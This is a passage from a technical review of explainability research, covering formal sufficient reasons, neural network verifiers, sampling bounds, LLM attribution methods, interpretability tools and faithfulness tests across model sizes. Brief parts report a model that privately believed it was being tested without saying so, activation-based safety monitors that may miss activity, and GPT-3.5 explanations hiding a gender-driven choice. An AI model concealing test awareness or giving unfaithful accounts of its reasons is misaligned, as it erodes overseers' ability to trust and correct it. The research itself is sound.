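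All these results concern the hardest networks of a given size, and the networks that people train may be much easier. The results also don't compare a network with one a thousand times larger. Barceló and colleagues come closest, proving that some questions about explanations are harder to answer for deeper networks than for shallow ones.

### Leaving out unrealistic changes

A robust sufficient reason may have to hold under changes to the input that would never happen. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that distinguishes pictures of the digit 0 from pictures of the digit 1. Among real pictures of either digit, fixing a few pixels might guarantee the label "0". But if someone fills the remaining pixels with part of a cat, the tree may output "1", so those few pixels are not a robust sufficient reason.

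The remedy is a second model, $\pi$, that outputs 1 for realistic inputs, so that the check can ignore everything else:

$$\pi(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z$$

Amir and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, explaining the first model then becomes at least as hard as explaining the second. For example, suppose a decision tree answers "0" for one particular picture and "1" for everything else. A set of pixels is sufficient for that picture only if $\pi$ rejects every other way of filling in the rest, so checking sufficiency requires searching through the behaviour of $\pi$. Recognising realistic pictures is usually harder than telling 0 from 1, so $\pi$ may well be a neural network. If it is, finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes Σ2P-complete, up from NP-complete for a decision tree and from tractable for a linear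 model.

The proof is also only as reliable as $\pi$, which in practice will sometimes be wrong. Even with a perfect $\pi$, the problem of the two thermometers that always agree remains, because the thermometer the model doesn't use would still count as a sufficient reason.

### Averaging over many predictions

One change to the question makes it much easier. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, compare explanations of single predictions with *global* ones, which describe a model's behaviour on average. They score a set of features by how often the prediction stays the same when those features keep their values and the rest vary, averaged over all inputs $x$:

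$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\Pr_{z}\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Take a model with two on-off features that answers "no" only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and suppose all four inputs are equally likely:

| Features held fixed | Chance of the same answer for the input (1, 1) | Average over all four inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

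For the single input, fixing $x_1$ makes the prediction less secure than fixing nothing. Because of such reversals, a search that drops one feature at a time can stop at a set that isn't subset-minimal. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that adding a feature never lowers the average, so the same search always finds a subset-minimal set for global explanations. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, the search takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. For single predictions, the probabilistic version is NP-hard even for decision trees.

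An auditor could use this result to learn which columns a lender's model generally depends on, but it wouldn't help a refused applicant. The auditor would also need to prepare the data carefully. If every applicant in the dataset has a different income, fixing income leaves only one matching row, so the prediction can't vary. Income would then be a perfect global explanation even of a model that doesn't use it.

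### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Software called a *neural network verifier* can prove robust sufficient reasons for some real networks. This is difficult because of the non-linear steps, each of which either passes a value on or outputs zero. If the permitted changes could put a step in either state, the verifier may have to check both, so $k$ undecided steps can mean up to $2^k$ cases. Verifiers skip most of these by computing bounds on the output that rule out whole groups of cases.

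VeriX, a tool from 2023, frees features one by one as described above and calls a verifier at each step. It usually permits only limited changes, such as raising or lowering each pixel's brightness by up to a quarter of the full range. Such a proof doesn't cover changing a bright pixel to black.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, sped up the procedure by reusing work from one step in the next. On a network with 100 non-linear steps, the average time to explain a picture of a traffic sign fell from 477 seconds to 30. They also tried larger networks, and these are their times for handwritten digits on a single graphics processor:

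| Non-linear steps in the network | Largest permitted change to a pixel | Average time per digit | Digits tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.1 | 21 seconds | 100 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 48 seconds | 100 |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 74 minutes | 3 |

The last two rows are for colour pictures, which are slightly larger than the digits. The time rises much more slowly than the number of steps, but the rows aren't fully comparable. For the last two, the researchers gave the verifier 60 seconds per question and let it mark a pixel as "unknown" when time ran out. They had also trained or chosen those two networks for provable robustness, so ordinary networks of the same size are probably harder to verify.

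Without the "unknown" category, the explanations took between 45 minutes and 7 hours each. On the largest network, the average explanation of a digit kept 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier validly proved that the other 332 could vary together without changing the prediction, but it kept each of the 452 because it ran out of time without finding a change that mattered. Such an explanation is correct but tells the user very little. With the new category, the verifier found prediction-flipping changes for about 207 pixels and left about 249 unknown.

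The difficulty of proving an explanation correct depends on the number of input features as well as the size of the network. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, compared VeriX with their own method on networks of up to 14 layers, allowing 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. Most of their networks had 50 neurons per layer. When they increased this to 200, VeriX failed to produce explanations in most of the image tasks, which have 784 or 3,072 inputs. It still did well on two medical tables with 13 and 15 inputs. They left out VeriX+, a faster successor, because they couldn't get it to run on most of their tests.

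Their own method gains speed by keeping some or all neurons in the state they have for the original input, on or off, and proving the prediction only for inputs that respect this. The result is a formula instead of a list of features. In their toy example, a network with three inputs between 0 and 4 gives the first class to $(1, 1, 3)$, and the method can guarantee that class whenever

$$x_2 \le x_1 + x_3$$

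Any two of the three features are also a sufficient reason here, but the formula covers many more inputs and describes how the features work together. For realistic networks, the formula for one explanation can reach hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. Kolárik and colleagues can extract a picture from such a formula in seconds, but nobody could read the formula itself.

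Approximate bounds make proofs practical for larger networks. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact check with one that needs less computation but overestimates how much the output can change. If the prediction is safe even under the overestimate, it is safe in the network, so the proof still holds, though the explanation may keep features that could have been freed. The method can also free many features at once by bounding their joint effect, since testing each separately would miss cases like the two-sensor alarm. It produced the first such explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, where exact methods are impractical.

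Developers can also choose a model that is easier to verify, such as an additive model made of small networks. A verifier can then work out separately how far each feature could lower the score, and the smallest sufficient reason consists of the features that could lower it most. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that for these models the number of verifier calls grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) proves that the problem is Σ2P-hard again once features can interact, even in groups of limited size. It also reports that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

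### Estimating instead of proving

The lender could instead ask how often the prediction would change, and accept a small error. It draws permitted changes at random, runs the model on each and takes the average. If every result lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of independent samples that is enough for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$:

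$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Counting exactly how many changes keep the prediction is intractable in general, but estimating their share to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes only 18,445 random samples. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of weights or possible changes, so the same sample size is enough for $10^{44}$ cases as for a million.

Different claims need different numbers of samples:

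| Claim | Samples for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| The share of changes that keep this prediction, to within 0.01 | 18,445 |
| The average fall in the score over many pictures when a patch is hidden, to within 0.01 | 73,778, because a fall can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 |
| At most 1% of changes flip the prediction | 299, if none of the 299 flips it |
| No change flips the prediction | Every case, unless the tester knows more about the model |

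Jin and colleagues use the third kind of result to certify what they call hard stability, meaning that no small addition to an explanation changes the prediction. Sampling can't establish this unless it covers every possible addition. With 49 patches visible and 147 hidden, there are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three more. Even if the prediction stays the same in 299 sampled cases, more than 5,000 of the others could still change it. In one of their examples, three extra patches changed the prediction from "loggerhead sea turtle" to "coral reef". A tester could try every combination of so few extra patches, but that soon becomes impossible as the number of patches grows.

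Rare exceptions can matter. Suppose a model changes its answer only when 20 specific on-off features are all on, as they might be in a watermark. A random setting of the features triggers this about once in a million draws, so 18,445 samples have less than a 2% chance of finding it. If they miss it, the estimated probability of a change is zero, which is accurate to within 0.01 but doesn't help an auditor looking for the watermark.

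Sampling also doesn't help with choosing which pictures to sample. If hiding patches makes the pictures unlike those the model was trained on, sampling gives a precise average over unusual pictures. Jin and colleagues' measure also compares the model's answer for each enlarged explanation with its answer for the explanation alone, not for the original photograph. If the model answers "maze" both times, the explanation counts as stable, even if the model gives a different answer for the photograph. Running the model once on the photograph would catch this.

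The number of features matters again when a tester wants to estimate many averages at once. With a fixed baseline, the tester needs about 179,000 random orders of arrival for the same inequality to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated Shapley values of all 196 patches are within 0.01 of the true values. Each order takes 197 runs of the model, so the total is about 35 million runs. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the inequality doesn't guarantee it.

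Each run also takes more computation on a larger model. If the model uses all its weights in every run, having a hundred times as many weights means roughly a hundred times as much arithmetic. At a hundredth of a second per run, 18,445 samples take about three minutes, and at one second they take about five hours. Running many samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. A lender that wants this guarantee for each refused applicant has to repeat all the runs for each one.

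## What changes when the model is a large language model?

A large language model generates its answer in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 predictions, each based on the prompt and the answer so far. Anyone explaining the answer must first decide which of these predictions to explain.

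Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, and one sentence of a summary advises stopping a blood thinner. The doctor wants to know which part of the notes led to that sentence. A common choice of score is the log-probability of the sentence as the model wrote it:

$$f(x) = \sum_{t \in O} \log p(y_t \mid x,\ y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $O$ is the set of token positions in the sentence. This score depends on the exact wording. If a change to the notes makes the model more likely to write "discontinue warfarin" than "stop taking warfarin", the score falls even though the advice is the same. The tester can instead let the model write a new summary and check whether it still gives that advice, but this check usually requires a second model.

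### Tokens, sentences or documents

The features can be tokens, sentences or whole documents, and the number of model runs depends heavily on the choice. Take a prompt of ten documents, each with 20 sentences of 25 tokens:

| Feature | Number in the prompt | Runs to remove each one once | Runs to try every combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Sentence | 200 | 200 | About $10^{60}$ |
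| Token | 5,000 | 5,000 | About $10^{1505}$ |

Each run also takes more computation when the prompt is longer. Using larger features, such as whole sentences, takes fewer runs but hides detail. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) gives the example of a film review containing the phrase "very little positive", which a model correctly labelled negative. A single score for the whole sentence can't show whether the model used the full phrase or misread "positive" and relied on something else.

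In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) attribute answers to prompt sentences rather than tokens because a token means little on its own. Their prompts averaged about 15 sentences, which can be kept or removed in 32,768 combinations, so they capped LIME at 1,000 runs per prompt. Their own method uses 20,000 runs once, to train a small network on which prompt sentences go with which answer sentences. It needs no more runs after that, so beyond 20 prompts it uses fewer runs in total than LIME. But it explains each new answer from patterns in earlier answers, without testing how the language model responds to changes in the new prompt.

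People with access to the model's internal values can avoid most of the runs. When Huang and Chan explained film reviews on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, a method that blanks out tokens one by one took 45.2 seconds per review. Integrated Gradients took 6.45 seconds and the plain gradient took 0.63. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) score all the input tokens, or all of the model's internal components, in one forward and one backward pass. Measuring the components by intervention takes a separate run for each one.

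The saving comes from treating parts of the network as linear, so someone has to check whether that approximation is good enough. Jantsch and colleagues use removal tests. On film reviews, zeroing the tokens their method ranked highest gave a score of 69.3 (lower is better), compared with 84.4 for random tokens and 84.5 for the tokens the plain gradient ranked highest.

### Larger numbers, better scores

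Removing words outright leaves a broken text, so Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test in 2024. The tester scales the attributions to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution $s_i$. For the other words, the tester sets the numbers that represent them in the model to zero. If $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the model's output probabilities, and $\Delta_0$ is the change when every word is blank, then

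$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\bar\Delta}{\Delta_0}$$

Soft-NS is a version of sufficiency, and Soft-NC is a version of comprehensiveness. For $\bar\Delta$, which is used in Soft-NC, the tester keeps each word with probability $1 - s_i$ instead. High values are good on both measures.

Huang and Chan noticed that the expected number of words kept for Soft-NS is just the sum of the attributions. A method that gives larger numbers leaves more of the text in place, and the output then changes less. These are some of their results on film reviews, where Grad-ELLM is their own method, which combines gradients with attention:

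| Attribution | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blanking tokens one by one | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers came second out of the eight attributions tested.

The correction makes every method keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the words. The tester raises all of a method's attributions to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

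$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. Suppose one method gives the words of a four-word text the attributions (0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04), and another gives (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2). They rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1 word on average and the second keeps 1.8. With $\pi = 0.45$, $\alpha$ is 1/2 for the first method and 1 for the second. The square roots of the first method's numbers are the second method's numbers, so the two now get the same score. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

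After the correction, random numbers came last on sufficiency for all three models Huang and Chan tested, averaged over five datasets. But on comprehensiveness, random numbers still beat at least two real methods on each model. On the largest model, with 70 billion weights, random numbers scored 0.377 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.366. Most methods beat random numbers only when $\pi$ was above 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the attributions put the most important words in the wrong order.

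Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models, but on one of them it led by only 0.520 to 0.517. Huang and Chan used these same scores to choose how many layers it combines, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. The correction equalises only the amount of text, so the blanked-out inputs may still be out-of-distribution.

### Answers from memory

If a prompt says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and a tester deletes that sentence, a language model may still write "Warsaw" because it learned the fact in training. The model's memory then acts as a backup that the tester can't remove by editing the prompt.

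Rezaee and colleagues may have run into this problem. They gave models a list of facts about a person from Wikipedia and asked for a biography based only on those facts. For one sentence of the biography, they removed the facts that an explanation named and had the model write a new biography. A separate model then scored how far the new text still implied the original sentence. For Llama 8B the scores were:

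| Facts in the new prompt | Chosen by their method | Chosen at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the chosen facts | 0.620 | 0.408 |
| All except the chosen facts | 0.512 | 0.652 |

The method identifies facts that matter, since removing them lowers the score more than removing random ones. But 0.512 is still high for a sentence whose supposed sources have been removed. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to the model's memory.

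They didn't test that explanation separately, and there are others. The remaining facts may imply the missing ones. The scoring also discards the verdict "neither implied nor contradicted" and divides everything between the other two, so a biography that doesn't mention the birthplace could score near 0.5. They also measured the original sentence's log-probability, scaled so that the full prompt gives 1 and an empty prompt gives 0. When they removed the facts that shared words with the sentence, the score was 0.542 by implication but 0.197 by log-probability. The log-probability scale subtracts what the model can produce with no prompt, so it may leave out some of the effect of memory.

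The choice of measure also changes which explanation looks best. Simple word matching, which doesn't use the language model to choose the facts, scored worse than their method on implication but far better on log-probability and similarity of meaning.

A tester could check whether a model took a fact from the prompt or from its training by changing the fact in the prompt instead of deleting it. If the prompt says that Curie was born in Vienna and the model writes "Vienna", it must have used the prompt. If it writes "Warsaw", it probably relied on what it learned in training, at least when the prompt contradicts that. Biographies of invented people would be a cleaner test, because the model learned nothing about them in training.

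### Influence that passes through the model's own words

A language model also uses its own earlier sentences. Suppose the prompt is "Ann has 3 apples. Ben has twice as many. How many do they have together?" The model writes "Ben has 6 apples" and then "Together they have 9." If a tester deletes the second sentence of the prompt but leaves "Ben has 6 apples" in the answer, the total probably stays at 9. If the model instead has to rewrite the whole answer from the shortened prompt, it can't work out how many apples Ben has. The first test measures the deleted sentence's direct influence on the total, and the second also includes its influence through the intermediate step.

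According to Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, many methods for explaining generated text count only the direct influence of the prompt. Their alternative, CAGE, has three steps:

1. Compute attributions for each generated sentence, using any existing method and scoring all earlier sentences, including the model's own.
2. Set negative attributions to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that each sentence has shares of credit that add up to 1.
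3. Pass the credit that went to a generated sentence back to that sentence's own sources, until all of it rests on the prompt.

Suppose "Together they have 9" gets 0.3 of its credit from Ann's sentence and 0.7 from "Ben has 6 apples", which in turn got half its credit from each of the first two prompt sentences. Direct attribution gives Ann's sentence 0.3 and Ben's nothing. CAGE gives Ann's sentence $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ and Ben's 0.35. If $A$ is the table of all the shares, the totals are

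$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and each further term adds the paths with one more step. The sum ends after a finite number of terms because influence only runs forward through the text.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on models of 3 to 8 billion weights. They inserted irrelevant sentences into short maths problems and measured how many of the real sentences got a reasonable share of the credit (half to one and a half times an equal share). CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. For one method on a model with 4 billion weights, the score rose from 0.191 to 0.442.

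This measure can give a perfect score to an attribution that doesn't distinguish real sentences from irrelevant ones. In the printed example, the two kinds alternate. With three real sentences and two irrelevant ones, equal credit gives each real sentence 0.2, which is within the permitted range of 1/6 to 1/2. Passing credit back along many paths tends to spread it out, so part of CAGE's gain may come from this flaw in the measure.

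The other evidence comes from deletion tests, which replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in all 80 main comparisons, by an average of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other datasets. Both sides of each comparison used the same attribution method, so the improvement must come from the graph. But the evaluation is again a removal test, and two of the five methods compute attributions by replacing sentences with the same token.

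The graph can also credit the wrong source. Suppose one prompt sentence gives Ben's age and another gives his city, and the model combines them into "Ben is 40 and lives in Leeds". If a later sentence uses only the city, CAGE still passes some of the credit to the prompt sentence about his age. And because the shares always add up to 1, the prompt gets all the credit even for a sentence that the model based mostly on what it learned in training.

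### Small open models and large closed ones

Most of these experiments used models that are small by the standards of late 2026:

| Experiments | Number of weights in the models |
| --- | --- |
| Walker and Ewetz | 3 to 8 billion |
| Rezaee and colleagues | 8 and 9 billion, and GPT-4o-Mini, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Up to 32 billion |
| Huang and Chan | 7, 8 and 70 billion |

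Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the largest models researchers can now inspect have trillions of weights. A model with one trillion weights is 125 times as large as one with 8 billion. Attributions are not necessarily worse for larger models. Huang and Chan found much the same pattern at 70 billion weights as at 8 billion, though that is only one comparison, and 70 billion is well short of a trillion.

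Limited access is a more definite obstacle. Many companies let customers use their best models only by sending and receiving text. A customer then can't compute gradients, read attention weights or blank out a word inside the network, which rules out Grad-ELLM, the soft removal tests and the method of Jantsch and colleagues. If the company doesn't return token probabilities either, the customer can't measure how a sentence's log-probability changes. The customer can still alter the prompt and compare the new answers, train a second model on the results, or ask the model to explain itself. The developer can use every method, so a hospital that buys access has to trust the developer's tests or rely on the weaker ones it can run itself.

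### Explanations of activity inside the model

With CAGE, researchers can trace only the steps a model writes down, and newer models may need to write down fewer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. To follow the unwritten steps, researchers have to study the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes.

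Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent years trying to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. Producing a complete account has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

A common explanation for the difficulty is *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Cammarata recalls a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. If this is right, researchers have to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and then check that network too. That check is easy to get wrong, because autoencoders can score about as well on a random network as on a trained one. *The Dead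 Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

Cammarata now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for the hard-to-interpret neurons in the image network that had led much of the field to accept the idea. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also claims that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this for language models with tests of whether a short description of a neuron predicts when it will be active.

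A description of a neuron is easier to check than an attribution because anyone with the weights can run the model and compare the description with how active the neuron was. But even with a correct description of every neuron, we still wouldn't know which ones led to a particular answer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these results carry over to models whose designs are secret.

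Anthropic has had more success translating activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model being explained. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

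However, a false sentence in the description doesn't make the reconstruction worse if the second copy has learned to ignore it. The researchers acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, for example, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

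Another of the team's tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some parts of the text was corrupting its results. Their improved version discards much of that noise, then filters out spurious words. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps in the models' reasoning more reliably, but the filter could make a reading look more sensible without making it more accurate.

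Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. If a translation looks harmless, the activity behind it may have been harmless, or the translation may have left something out. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to serve as the main safeguard.

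## Do explanations get less accurate as models get bigger?

Whether explanations become less accurate as models get bigger is a separate question from whether their accuracy becomes harder to measure, though people often confuse the two. If a hospital replaced its language model with one ten times as large, the new model's explanations might be more accurate but take ten times as much computation to test, or they might be less accurate but no harder to test.

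Several recent studies address the first question by running the same test on models of different sizes. Their scores still need careful interpretation, because the test itself can work better or worse on larger models, as some metrics did in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments with edited facts.

### Image networks with 7 to 303 million weights

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 image networks (ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers). They made heatmaps with the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP (which approximates Shapley values), and a method that shuffles patches between pictures. Their three datasets came with masks marking the relevant part of the picture: pets in one, Covid infections on chest X-rays in another, and pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) in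 the third.

If the mask $M$ covers $K$ pixels, their main score takes the $K$ pixels with the highest attributions, $P_K$, and measures how many fall inside it:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|P_K \cap M|}{K}$$

A heatmap of random numbers would score, on average, the fraction of the picture that the mask covers, so that fraction is the baseline for the results. The last column is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive picture higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

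| Pictures | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap across networks and methods | Classification (AUC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.293 to 0.458 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Covid | 0.181 | 0.195 to 0.377 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.033 | 0.77 to 0.87 |

The networks classified pneumothorax fairly well, but their heatmaps hardly overlapped with it.

Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical tests of the effect of size, using this score and a second one that also counts negative attributions. In 48 tests they found no significant difference. In 31 a smaller network matched or beat the largest in its family, and in 11 the largest did best. Each family had only two to four sizes, so chance alone would put the largest first in roughly 10 to 21 of the 42 tests that found a difference. Most of the differences were also very small. Overall, the tests give no evidence that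 size helps or hurts.

It may not be much evidence about size, because many of the scores were close to chance for every network. On the second score, random attributions get 0.5, and the three gradient-based methods other than Grad-CAM got between 0.495 and 0.504. Grad-CAM scored 0.155 to 0.225 on pets, which Cedro and Chlebus describe as clearly above a baseline of zero. But Grad-CAM has no negative attributions, and a positive heatmap spread evenly over the picture would score half the mask's share, or about 0.149.

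Like the pointing game, overlap with a mask measures plausibility unless someone has shown that the network relies on the masked region. Nobody had shown that here. A network might instead recognise pneumothorax from a drainage tube outside the mask. Cedro and Chlebus accept that overlap is only a proxy, and suggest that the networks may have relied on something outside the masks.

The pneumothorax masks are also small, covering 1.4% of the picture on average. That is about the area of a 27-pixel-wide square in a 224-pixel-wide picture. If a heatmap marks a square of that size 13 pixels too low and too far right, only about a quarter of the marked square overlaps the mask. The same error on an average pet mask would leave an overlap of about 80%.

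Finally, the larger networks were mostly no better at the task. On pneumothorax, the smallest and largest ResNets both had an AUC of 0.86, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one (0.80 against 0.83). The datasets had only about 4,000 to 12,000 images each, which may be too few for the extra weights to help. So the study doesn't compare less capable networks with more capable ones.

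### Does the explanation mention what mattered?

Researchers evaluate self-explanations with *counterfactual tests*, because an explanation in words has no heatmap to compare with a mask. They change the input, see whether the model's answer changes, and check whether the explanation fits that result.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials, citing age, skills and personal traits. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations never mentioned gender. They measure faithfulness as the correlation, across all the concepts in a question, between how much changing a concept affects the model's answers and how often its explanations cite that concept.

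*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study of model size, tested 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. It inserted a single random adjective or adverb into common-sense questions. In one question, a model had to decide whether a man sweeping the ground near a building must be outdoors. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", a 72-billion-weight Qwen model went from 99.8% confident that the text left this open to 93.8% confident that he was outdoors. Its explanation cited the sweeping but didn't mention "greyish".

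Counting only the influential words that an explanation mentions would reward a model for repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of words that made no difference. If $T$ is the share of influential words mentioned and $F$ the share of harmless ones, their score for a single style of explanation is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + T - F)$$

The score is 0.5 if the mentions are unrelated to what mattered and 1 if they match it perfectly. Each model is asked for explanations of several lengths, and the results are combined into one area under a curve.

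This matters because earlier measures, based on correlation, depend heavily on how long the explanations are. Suppose a model's long explanations mention 90% of the influential words and 30% of the harmless ones, and its short explanations mention 40% and 2%. The formula gives 0.80 for the long ones and 0.69 for the short ones. But if only 1.4% of insertions change the answer, as with the largest Qwen model on one dataset, the correlation is 0.15 for the long explanations and 0.28 for the short ones. A larger model could appear more or less faithful by correlation just because it writes more.

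Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations by the new score, and every measure rose with accuracy on the task. Siegel and colleagues caution that on common-sense questions, a good model probably relies on the same things as a person would, so it can give a faithful explanation just by giving a plausible one. Giving a plausible explanation wouldn't be enough in a case like the nursing job, where the model's developers would disapprove of its real reason. The test also misses influential words that duplicate other evidence, as in the two-sensor alarm.

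### Can the model flip its own answer?

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models. Each model classified a text, edited the text as little as possible to try to change its own answer, and then classified the edited version. An explanation counted as faithful if the answer changed. The share of faithful explanations rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7).

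The gains were not spread evenly over the sizes. These are the flip rates for judging film reviews and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, averaged over the three prompts they tried:

| Model | Weights | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 1 billion | 4% | 20% |
| Llama | 3 billion | 46% | 23% |
| Llama | 8 billion | 90% | 63% |
| Llama | 70 billion | 89% | 88% |
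| Qwen | 1.5 billion | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen | 3 billion | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen | 7 billion | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen | 14 billion | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen | 32 billion | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen | 72 billion | 87% | 94% |

Going from 8 to 70 billion weights is about three doublings, so the average gain per doubling would add up to 37 points. Llama gained 25 points on sentence pairs and lost one on film reviews. Most of the average comes from very small models, some of which may simply be bad at following the instruction to edit a text. The rate also can't exceed 100%, so the trend has to flatten at some point.

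A successful flip is fairly weak evidence about the original answer. A model could flip a positive review by adding "I hated every minute of it" without changing what made the review positive. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how many of the edits fell on passages that people had marked as evidence. This rose by 3.2 points per doubling, but it measures plausibility, not faithfulness. When they told the models to list the important words before editing, the edits matched the human markings better but didn't consistently flip more answers.

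### Does the explanation help predict other answers?

If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease mainly because of the patient's age, someone who reads this should be better at guessing its diagnosis for a younger patient. *Simulatability* measures how well an observer can predict a model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used five other language models as the observers. Each one guessed a model's answer to a related question, once without its explanation of the first answer and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the observers' average accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

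$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve. For the largest Qwen 3 model tested, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%. The possible improvement was 28.8 points and the explanations supplied 10.3, so the score is 36%.

The related questions came from real tables of patients, employees and so on, and differed from the original in at most two columns. These are the scores for all 18 models:

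| Family | Sizes, from small to large | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion | 11, 16, 24, 29, 34 and 36% |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | 18, 37, 34 and 35% |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini and GPT-5.2 | 33, 34 and 35% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | 27, 34 and 28% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash and Pro | 31 and 28% |

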